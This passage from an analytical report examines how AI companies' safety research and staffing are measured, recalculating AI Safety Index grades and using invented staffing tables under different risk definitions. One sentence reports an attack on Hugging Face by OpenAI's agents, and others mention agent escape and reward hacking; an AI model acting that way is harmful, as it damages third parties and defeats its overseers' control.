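| Removal of dangerous abilities ("unlearning") | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
| Safety of several interacting AI systems | 0 |
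| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

These figures are now out of date. The 2024 count found no papers on control from any of the three companies, but when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) surveyed companies this spring, OpenAI listed "safety oversight & control" among its safety teams and projects.

If Delaney and colleagues had counted work on all harms from AI, they would have included papers on bias, privacy and false information. They did not collect those papers, so nobody can calculate the wider total from their data. Their definition still let in some work on everyday harms. They note that the largest category, human feedback (31 papers), includes methods that stop chatbots from insulting users. The same methods make a chatbot more helpful, and therefore easier to sell. Someone counting only work against catastrophes would have to decide how many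 of the 31 papers to keep, which could change the total a lot.

Faults in the code made an earlier version of the count miss some relevant papers, and Delaney and colleagues had to issue a correction.

A total of 80 papers is also hard to judge without knowing how much else the companies published. A January 2026 blog post, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, looks at safety's share of each company's research. Its author, who thinks the share should be very high, starts with a ranking they describe as common in the safety community. Anthropic comes first, followed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, and finally the Chinese companies Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba. The post compares this belief with what the companies publish. A share is better than a count for comparing large and small companies, but it still depends on which papers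 count as safety.

### Research on products in use

The 2024 count left out work on systems that people already use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reused part of that count's data on Anthropic and OpenAI but included research from both before and after a product's release. It counted any research that identifies or reduces harms from AI, or that makes models safer or more reliable. This definition covers more than harms, because a paper that makes a model more reliable can count even if nobody was at risk.

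They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. At least one author of each worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or for one of six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "security" and "alignment", then had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review also has 383 papers, but this seems to be a coincidence.)

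For most of their results, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors worked for OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, even under a wide definition, safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers on generative AI (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent).

Strauss and colleagues criticize the companies' choice of which kinds of safety to study. Most of the companies' work was on alignment and on testing models, largely before release. The paper says that bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers". This is too strong, since OpenAI's April 2025 framework refers to research on fairness in chatbots as part of the company's wider safety work. But Strauss and colleagues are probably right that universities do much more of this research.

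To look for neglected harms, they searched all the generative AI papers for words related to eight topics. The table gives the number of papers after dividing the credit.

| Topic | Examples of search words | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hallucinations, coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | Hospital, clinician | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | Finance, financial | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | Disinformation, phishing | 8 | 53 |
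| Disclosure | Audits, model cards | 7 | 15 |
| Influence on behaviour | Persuasion, sycophancy, addictive | 6 | 16 |
| Commercial uses | Hiring, marketing | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | Copyright law, data attribution | 2 | 3 |

Of the companies' 1,527 papers, 67 (about 4 percent) covered at least one of these topics, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 papers (6 percent). A paper by the ten people would match the word "hiring" and would add noticeably to the five corporate papers on commercial uses.

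The 4 percent is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers. Many of the papers that matched the search are not about safety. Strauss and colleagues classed only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical ones as safety and reliability research, so a paper on a better model for financial forecasts could count towards the total. The search could also miss relevant work, such as a study of lonely people who rely on chatbots, if the title and abstract contained none of the chosen words. The figure is decent evidence that companies published little on these topics, but it is too rough for a precise comparison between 4 and 6 percent.

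Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, which can include work on everyday harms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now uses simulated multi-turn conversations to test how models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm before launch. It publishes the results in system cards. OpenAI introduced these tests after the study period, but a new count with the same rule would miss them, even though they concern the kind of harm that the study found companies neglecting.

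If AI safety covered only catastrophic risks, the same papers would support nearly the opposite conclusion. The companies' concentration on alignment and testing, which Strauss and colleagues describe as a gap, would look like a sensible focus on the worst risks. Research on bias, copyright and most medical errors would no longer count as safety. Some of the behavioural papers still would, because the search for that topic included "reward hacking", where a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

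They blame the concentration partly on commercial incentives and partly on what they call the ideology of existential risk. Their counts can't show how much each contributes. Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for safety research: a company's reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes its products more useful. Work on human feedback helps with all three to some extent, so a company that cared only about profit might publish much the same alignment papers as one that feared human extinction.

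### Safety's share of all AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory covers a much larger set of papers. It found no authoritative definition of AI safety research, so it wrote its own, which it describes as "very broad" in *Still a drop in the bucket*. It then trained a machine learning model to search a large research database for articles that fit the definition. The model sometimes includes articles by mistake, so the Observatory calls its totals estimates.

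Semafor reported in 2024 that the researchers deliberately looked beyond existential risks. It said they counted articles that "subject matter experts would consider highly relevant to the topic", a standard that leaves room for judgment. The topics included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data. The paper by the ten people would easily fall within this scope.

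The estimate people are most likely to quote, from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* (April 2024), is that safety made up 2 percent of all AI research from 2017 to 2022, or about 30,000 articles. The number of safety articles per year grew by 315 percent over that period. The next edition found about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023 and still called safety a small fraction of AI research.

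Those two editions share five of their six years, so the total could rise by 15,000 only if researchers published about 15,000 more safety articles in 2023 than in 2017, or if the Observatory's database or model changed. Such a change probably explains at least part of the rise, because the first edition averaged only 5,000 articles a year.

The latest edition of the Research Almanac covers 2019 to 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The Observatory lists Carnegie Mellon University first, with 646 safety articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Carnegie Mellon's count is not directly comparable with the 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because those papers cover less than half as many years and meet a much narrower definition of safety research.

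The 2 percent figure is also a poor measure of developers' work, because it is an average over universities, companies and governments worldwide. It covers research from 2022 and earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

Counting only catastrophic risks would exclude the articles on fairness and gender bias and so lower the share. Silva's narrow share of conference papers for 2020, 0.5 percent, gives a rough idea of how much lower, since it is a quarter of the Observatory's figure. But Silva's narrow share for 2025, 6.4 percent, is three times the Observatory's older broad share. Published figures for safety's share of AI research can therefore differ by a factor of twelve. In this case, the year and the choice of conferences may matter more than whether the count is limited to catastrophic risks.

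### Nine companies and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of counting papers. The latest AI Safety Index came out in July 2026. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk Assessment** (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, outside evaluators, rewards for finding faults
- **Current Harms** (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, past incidents, military use
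- **Safety Frameworks** (4): how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks
- **Existential Safety** (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- **Governance and Accountability** (4): company structure and protection for whistleblowers
- **Information Sharing** (10): openness about models, incidents and risks, and positions on regulation

The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert graded only the domains that fitted their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

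The Index has no single definition of safety. It covers both privacy and human extinction, so its scope is closer to all harms from AI than to catastrophic risks only. But everyday harms are a small part of it. The Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks categories mostly concern severe risks, and Existential Safety is entirely about them, so half of the overall score depends mainly on how a company handles potential catastrophes.

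The ten people's work would barely affect their employer's grade. The Institute describes nine indicators of current harms and mentions fairness by name in only one, a Stanford benchmark called HELM Safety. If the nine had equal weight, that benchmark would account for one ninth of one sixth of the overall score, or less than 2 percent, and fairness is only part of what it measures.

The Current Harms domain is narrow in other ways. One grader called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Institute agrees that benchmarks miss a lot, such as effects on education, the environment and people's independence of thought, and says the domain probably understates the extent of the harm.

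### The ranking without Current Harms or Existential Safety

Someone who counts only catastrophic risks as AI safety might want to remove Current Harms from the Index, while someone who cares only about harms that are already happening might prefer to remove Existential Safety. Both would stay if AI safety included all harms from AI.

The Future of Life Institute publishes overall scores to two decimal places but only letter grades for the domains. On its scale, a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. The overall grades show that each letter covers scores from its own value to just below the next letter's value. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is a C+ because it is below 2.7.

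This is enough to recalculate the scores within a narrow range. The overall score times six gives the sum of the six domain scores. Subtracting the unwanted domain and dividing by five gives the new average. For xAI without Current Harms, the calculation is:

1. The sum of its six domain scores is 0.65 × 6 = 3.90.
2. Its F in Current Harms means a score between 0 and 0.7.
3. At the top of that range, the new average is (3.90 − 0.7) ÷ 5 = 0.64.
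4. At the bottom, it is (3.90 − 0) ÷ 5 = 0.78.

The same method gives these results for all nine companies.

| Company | Published score | Current Harms grade | Score without it | Existential Safety grade | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 2.59–2.65 | D+ | 2.85–2.93 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.28–2.34 | D+ | 2.40–2.48 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.95–2.01 | D | 2.15–2.21 |
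| Meta | 1.32 | D- | 1.38–1.44 | F | 1.44–1.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | 0.66–0.72 | F | 0.92–1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | 0.64–0.70 | F | 0.90–1.04 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.64–0.78 | F | 0.64–0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0.36–0.42 | F | 0.42–0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.26–0.40 | F | 0.26–0.40 |

The top four companies stay in the same order whichever domain is removed. Without Current Harms, xAI catches up with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and their ranges overlap so much that any of the three could be fifth. DeepSeek and Mistral could also swap places. Without Existential Safety, only the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is uncertain, and they were already just a hundredth of a point apart.

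A simpler method is to replace each letter with its number and average the five that remain. Without Current Harms, this puts xAI alone in fifth place:

- xAI: (0.7 + 1.0 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) ÷ 5 = 0.54
- Alibaba Cloud: (0 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.0) ÷ 5 = 0.48
- Z.ai: (0 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) ÷ 5 = 0.34

But this method treats every F as a zero and rounds every other grade down, so its averages are too low and its ranking of companies with similar scores is unreliable. Even when it includes all six domains, it puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, the reverse of the published order.

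xAI gains from the removal of Current Harms because it did badly there, partly over the Grok images that California's SB 53 also leaves out. In both cases, a boundary limited to catastrophes makes the company's record look better than a wider one would. The recalculated order is also closer to the ranking in the January blog post, which puts xAI above Z.ai and Alibaba.

The choice of domains affects the grades more than the ranking. The Institute stresses that no company scored above a C+. Without the Existential Safety domain, Anthropic would get a B-, and OpenAI would rise from a C to a C+. The Institute's point therefore depends on its decision to grade plans for controlling superhuman AI, where no company scored above a D+.

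These results are only a rough test of the two boundaries, because removing the Current Harms domain also removes some work against catastrophes. The domain includes benchmarks of resistance to misuse and checks on whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Both matter for biological weapons as well as for lesser harms such as insults.

A company's rank can also change between editions because the Institute changes what it measures. Since the winter edition, xAI has fallen from fourth place to seventh. In the same period, the Institute added two indicators to Current Harms, one for serious incidents and one for military use. xAI also failed to return the company survey for the first time since the first edition. The lower rank therefore doesn't prove that xAI's conduct got worse, though it may well have.

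### Disclosures of staff and spending

The Institute's April 2026 survey asked companies to name each team that worked mainly on technical safety research, describe its purpose, and give its approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. Its examples of safety research included interpretability, alignment evaluations and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also asked companies to separate immediate product safety, such as filters for harmful requests, from longer-term research.

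Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a staff count. It reported "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center, which works on product safety, including stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without saying how many people were in them.

Z.ai's answer gives a minimum number of people for one company, so there is nothing to compare it with. It's also unclear how many of those people would count if safety covered only catastrophic risks. The same filter may block both nerve agent instructions and racist jokes, and its builders can hardly divide their hours between the two.

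The graders raised Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades for Safety Frameworks slightly because both companies had dedicated safety teams, although neither has published a framework. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

OpenAI gave the Institute more detail about funding than about staff. It said its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, had initially committed $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to "AI resilience". In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within twelve months, with resilience as a core focus. Resilience work includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI also described a $2 million grant programme for independent research on AI and mental health, which received more than 1,000 applications.

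The billion dollars can't be reported as OpenAI's safety budget, because some of it may go to medicine and OpenAI did not give the split in its answer. The mental health grants would count under a definition of safety that covers all harms, but not under one limited to catastrophic risks. These sums don't show how much OpenAI spends on its own safety staff, or whether the ten people's counterparts there have gained or lost colleagues.

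### Work that leaves little public trace

A company can do a lot of safety research without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons. Some research makes models more capable as well as safer, so publishing it would help competitors. Details of a defence can help attackers get past it. Sometimes researchers also don't want to spend weeks writing a paper.

Companies may also become more secretive over time. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons, and its shift towards building products could also explain the drop. If Google DeepMind withholds more of its safety research, a count of its papers will fall even if the same people are doing the same work.

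Trust and safety staff rarely appear in these measures. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, though every large chatbot company needs people to do this work. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI for its regular reports on malicious uses of its models, but a report on blocked accounts shows the misuse a company caught and gives little indication of how many people work on detecting it.

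Security staff are just as hard to count, even though some of their work fits the narrowest definition of AI safety. An engineer who stops criminals from stealing a model's weights may prevent them from using the model to build a weapon. The Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company that doubled its security team might see no change in its grade.

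The Institute grades privacy by how well a company protects its users' data. This is probably more useful to users than a staff count, but it measures results instead of effort. A company with two privacy engineers and a well-designed system could get a better grade than a company with fifty who are still repairing a bad system.

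## Counting one developer's staff under four boundaries

Even if a developer published exactly how many people work on each kind of risk, readers could still disagree about how many of them work on safety. This section uses an invented company to illustrate the disagreement.

The company has 2,000 technical staff, and 200 of them do work that someone might call safety, including the ten people who reduce bias in hiring advice. The table counts them under four lists of risks: those in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, the four compulsory risks in the EU's code of practice, and the causes in California's SB 53. The staff numbers are made up.

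| Work | Staff | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cyber misuse | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fraud and abusive imagery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reliability | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
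| Privacy, copyright and environment | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jobs and user autonomy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total without general methods** | **190** | **190** | **160** | **75** | **65** |
| Share of technical staff | 9.5% | 9.5% | 8% | 3.75% | 3.25% |
| General methods, such as interpretability | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share with general methods | 10% | 10% | 8.5% | 4.25% | 3.75% |

The developer could honestly say that 9.5 percent of its technical staff work on AI safety, or that 3.25 percent do. The first figure is almost three times the second.

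In the Report's own categories, the 2025 total consists of 90 people on malicious use, 75 on malfunctions and 25 on systemic risks. The 2026 figures are 90, 65 and 5.

Two of the totals may be slightly too high. The 2025 edition had no section on user autonomy, so perhaps not all of the last five people belong in its total. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a strict reading excludes work to stop the model from helping a human hacker. If 12 of the 20 cyber specialists did that work, California's total would fall to 53, or 2.65 percent.

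### Severe and ordinary harms in one category

Of the 90 people on malicious use, 40 deal with scams and with sexual images made without consent, and another 40 work on biological, chemical and cyber misuse. The total is therefore a poor measure of the developer's work against weapons and terrorism. If it hired 20 more people to catch fraud, the total would rise to 110 with no change in the developer's work on weapons. The malfunctions staff is just as mixed, since only 25 of its 75 people work on loss of control.

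Finer categories help only partly. One cyber specialist may stop the model from writing a program that steals one person's password, while another tests whether it could shut down a power grid. To count by severity, the developer would have to ask each person which harms they are trying to prevent, and many would name both small and enormous ones.

A real group of recruits has the same mixture. The OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists to prevent the misuse of its models for nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and financial fraud. The title refers to catastrophic misuse, but few frauds are catastrophes.

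All 32 would work on malicious use in the Report's sense. The EU code's four risks would cover the nuclear specialists and those who deal with large-scale cyberattacks, but not the fraud specialists, and probably not anyone who works on conventional explosives. If the 32 were split evenly among the four subjects, the EU count would be between 8 and 16. The even split is an assumption, and the OECD's summary is weak evidence of what the jobs involve because an AI system wrote it.

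### Reliability as product quality

The 40 people on reliability make up a quarter of the 2026 total. They try to stop the model from inventing facts and writing faulty code. This can be safety work, because a wrong drug dose in an answer can kill someone. But customers also pay more for a model that gets things right, so a developer that cared nothing about safety would still employ many of the same people.

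Without reliability, the 2026 count falls from 160 to 120, or 6 percent of staff, and the 2025 count falls to 150, or 7.5 percent. The EU and California counts stay the same because neither list includes reliability.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would classify the work by its aim. That is hard to do inside a company, because a manager usually wants fewer errors for both reasons and can cite either one, depending on the audience. It is easier to check what the work protects. Under NIST's definition of "safe", for example, the developer could count people who reduce errors that endanger life, health, property or the environment, and leave out those who make the model better at trivia. If 15 of the 40 met that test, the 2026 count would be 135, or 6.75 percent.

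Excluding all work that also helps sales would be a mistake. Companies want to buy models that keep their data private and don't help criminals, so a rule that strict would leave little except work that no customer values. Reliability is a problem mainly because of its size. When one line with a strong commercial purpose makes up a quarter of a total, readers need to see the total with and without it.

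### Three ways to assign shared work

The ten people on general methods don't belong to any one risk. Suppose their interpretability tools help equally with biological and chemical misuse, cyber misuse, reliability, bias and loss of control. The developer could assign them in three ways:

- Single assignment puts each person under one main risk. If all ten go under loss of control, that line grows from 25 to 35.
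- Multiple assignment puts each person under every risk their work helps with. All five lines grow by 10, so ten people produce 50 entries.
- Fractional assignment divides each person among the risks. All five lines grow by 2.

The choice changes the totals as follows.

| List | Single, under loss of control | Single, under reliability | Fractional | Multiple, all entries added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
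| 2025 Report | 200 (10%) | 200 (10%) | 200 (10%) | 240 |
| 2026 Report | 170 (8.5%) | 170 (8.5%) | 168 (8.4%) | 200 |
| EU code | 85 (4.25%) | 75 (3.75%) | 81 (4.05%) | 105 |
| California | 75 (3.75%) | 65 (3.25%) | 71 (3.55%) | 95 |

Single assignment is simple, and Delaney and colleagues used it for their count of 80 papers. It also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the main risk. A manager could raise the EU count by 13 percent, from 75 to 85, by reclassifying the ten people from reliability to loss of control without changing anyone's work.

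Multiple assignment is useful for counting the people who help prevent a particular harm. Here 30 people help prevent biological and chemical misuse, 20 of them full time. But the total number of entries counts some people more than once. A company that divided 240 entries by 2,000 staff would claim that 12 percent of them work on safety, when only 200 people, or 10 percent, do anything that could qualify.

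Fractional assignment gives the fairest shares if the fractions are roughly right. Strauss and colleagues could divide a paper's credit by counting its authors, but nobody can measure how much of an interpretability tool serves work on bias. Equal fifths are a guess, so a figure like 4.05 percent looks more precise than it is.

People outside general methods also split their time. If the 40 people working on fraud and abusive imagery spent a tenth of their time on filters that block weapons instructions, fractional assignment would move the equivalent of four full-time staff to biological and chemical misuse. The EU count would rise from 75 to 79, but the 2025 and 2026 totals would not change because those lists include both fraud and weapons.

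Fractional assignment is probably the best choice for a published percentage, with the multiple counts reported alongside it for individual risks. Using the same rule every year matters more than which rule a developer chooses, because a change of rule can look like a change in effort.

### Work that people outside the developer do

Only 5 of the 2,000 staff, or 0.25 percent, work on jobs and user autonomy. This isn't necessarily neglect, because much of the response to lost jobs has to come from people outside the company. A developer can study which tasks its model takes over, but it can't run unemployment insurance or decide what schools teach. A low number would be more worrying for biological misuse, because the developer controls the model that might give the dangerous help.

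A count of technical staff also misses some people inside the company, such as the lawyers who deal with copyright claims.

Anthropic pays for some work on economic effects that a staff count might not include. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company publishes an index of how people use its Claude models across the economy, and that its researchers model the possible effects of AI. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying economic change and the impact on society with governments. If a researcher cost $250,000 a year (another invented figure), the money would pay for 800 years of work. A count of Anthropic's staff would leave out that work if universities or government departments employed the researchers.

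A developer still needs someone on the subject, because it has records of what millions of people ask a chatbot to do at work, which outside economists can't easily find out. Five people who publish good data could help hundreds of researchers elsewhere, so for these risks the money and data a company provides are probably better evidence of its effort than its headcount.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

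Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy". Its security team had begun the effort in early April, partly because the company's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, but Anthropic did not say how many.

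Privacy is the easiest of the three subjects to place. It counts under the 2025 list and not under the other three.

Anthropic did not define "reliability". In the Report, the word concerns false or faulty output from a model, but engineers often use it for services that keep running without interruption. The engineers' meaning seems more likely here, because the results Anthropic listed include retiring old infrastructure and better monitoring of its computers, and none concerns invented facts. In that sense, reliability is on none of the four lists.

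Security is harder to place because the lists name harms, and security is a way of preventing them. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which helps against loss of control by making it harder for an AI agent to escape. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, which makes it harder for a thief to take a model and use it for an attack. The same measure covered accounts with access to customer data, so it also protected privacy. Anthropic's safety roadmap includes security as one of four headings, alongside safeguards, alignment and policy. Delaney and colleagues, however, excluded research on preventing model theft from their count.

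Anthropic did not say how many of the 150 worked on each subject, so the table assumes 50 on each to show how much the answers could differ. The lower figures exclude security and use the engineers' sense of reliability, while the higher ones include all security work and use the Report's sense of reliability.

| List | Security | Reliability | Privacy | How many of the 150 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
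| 2025 Report | Arguably | Only if it concerns the model's output | Yes | 50 to 150 |
| 2026 Report | Arguably | Only if it concerns the model's output | No | 0 to 100 |
| EU code | Arguably | No | No | 0 to 50 |
| California | Arguably | No | No | 0 to 50 |

On these assumptions, the claim that Anthropic moved 150 people to AI safety is true only under the widest list, and then only on a generous reading. The EU and California figures could be higher with a different split. For example, if 120 of the engineers worked on security, up to 120 might count under either.

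The move was also temporary. Anthropic required each team to meet certain conditions before its members returned to their old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. If each engineer spent three months on the effort, the 150 did about as much work as 38 permanent staff do in a year, so adding 150 to a count of permanent safety staff would overstate the effort by a factor of four.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* simplified the announcement, reporting that Anthropic "is seconding" the engineers to focus mainly on security. That leaves out reliability and privacy, and makes a move that began in April sound like a response to the incidents the company disclosed in July. A reader relying on the article could put all 150 engineers under security and count them as current staff.

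Even the share of staff is uncertain. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gives roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, which would make the 150 about 6.5 percent. But the company was growing fast. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over twelve months. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough estimate of at least 5,000 employees, which would make the 150 at most 3 percent. The estimate depends on how Anthropic counted employees for the second figure. In April, when the engineers moved, the share was probably between 3 and 6.5 percent.

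### A second move, and the figures developers leave out

Anthropic announced another staff move on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run models. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were now joining them.

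This group is smaller than the 150, but it may add more to a narrow count. Alignment and monitoring work fits loss of control, which is on all four lists. Privacy and reliability are not among the four destinations. Safeguards work is mixed, because filters can block fraud as well as weapons instructions. Adding the two moves together and reporting 250 new safety staff would be wrong, because most of the earlier teams had gone back to their old work and some people may have moved twice.

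These announcements give the number of people who moved but not how many already worked on each risk. The only staff count in the Future of Life Institute's survey is Z.ai's "10+". Neither source provides the numbers needed to fill in the invented table.

General claims are even harder to use. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI risks, and he named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. The invented developer has at most 70 people working on those risks, or 3.5 percent of its technical staff, and could probably make the same claim without lying.

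### How each count can mislead over time

Most readers want to know whether a developer is doing more or less on safety than before. The next table shows two ways the invented company's staffing could look in a second year. Its total technical staff stays at 2,000, and the table leaves out the ten people who work on general methods.

| | First year | Second year, plan A | Second year, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
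| Biological and chemical misuse | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Loss of control | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| Reliability | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Fraud and abusive imagery | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Bias | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Privacy, copyright and environment | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Cyber misuse, manipulation, jobs and autonomy | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| **Total, 2025 Report** | **190** | **210** | **155** |
| **Total, 2026 Report** | **160** | **180** | **145** |
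| **Total, EU code** | **75** | **55** | **85** |
| **Total, California** | **65** | **45** | **75** |

Under plan A, the developer doubles its reliability team and cuts 20 people from its work on weapons and loss of control. Its safety staff grow from 160 to 180 by the 2026 list but shrink from 65 to 45, or 31 percent, by California's list. A journalist who had only the wider count would report progress in a year when the company cut its work on the worst outcomes.

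Under Plan B, the California count rises by 15 percent because ten more people work on loss of control. But the developer has also disbanded the bias team, halved the group on privacy, copyright and the environment, and cut 25 people who protected users from scams and abusive images. The California count includes none of these 45 losses. The count under the 2026 list falls by 15, but it leaves out the 20 people lost from the bias team and the privacy group.

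Changing lists between years can be much more misleading. If a company reported 65 safety staff in the first year under California's list, then followed plan A and reported 180 in the second under the 2026 list, its effort would seem to have almost tripled, even though both numbers would be correct. Publishing the separate lines would prevent this because readers could apply the same list to both years.

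Growth makes the comparison harder even when the list stays the same. Suppose the invented developer doubles to 4,000 technical staff and raises its California count from 65 to 90. The count rises by 38 percent, but its share of technical staff falls from 3.25 to 2.25 percent. The count matters more for judging whether enough people are available to test whether the next model can help with weapons. The share is a better guide to the company's priorities, and it would be the more worrying figure if most of the 2,000 new staff were making models more capable.
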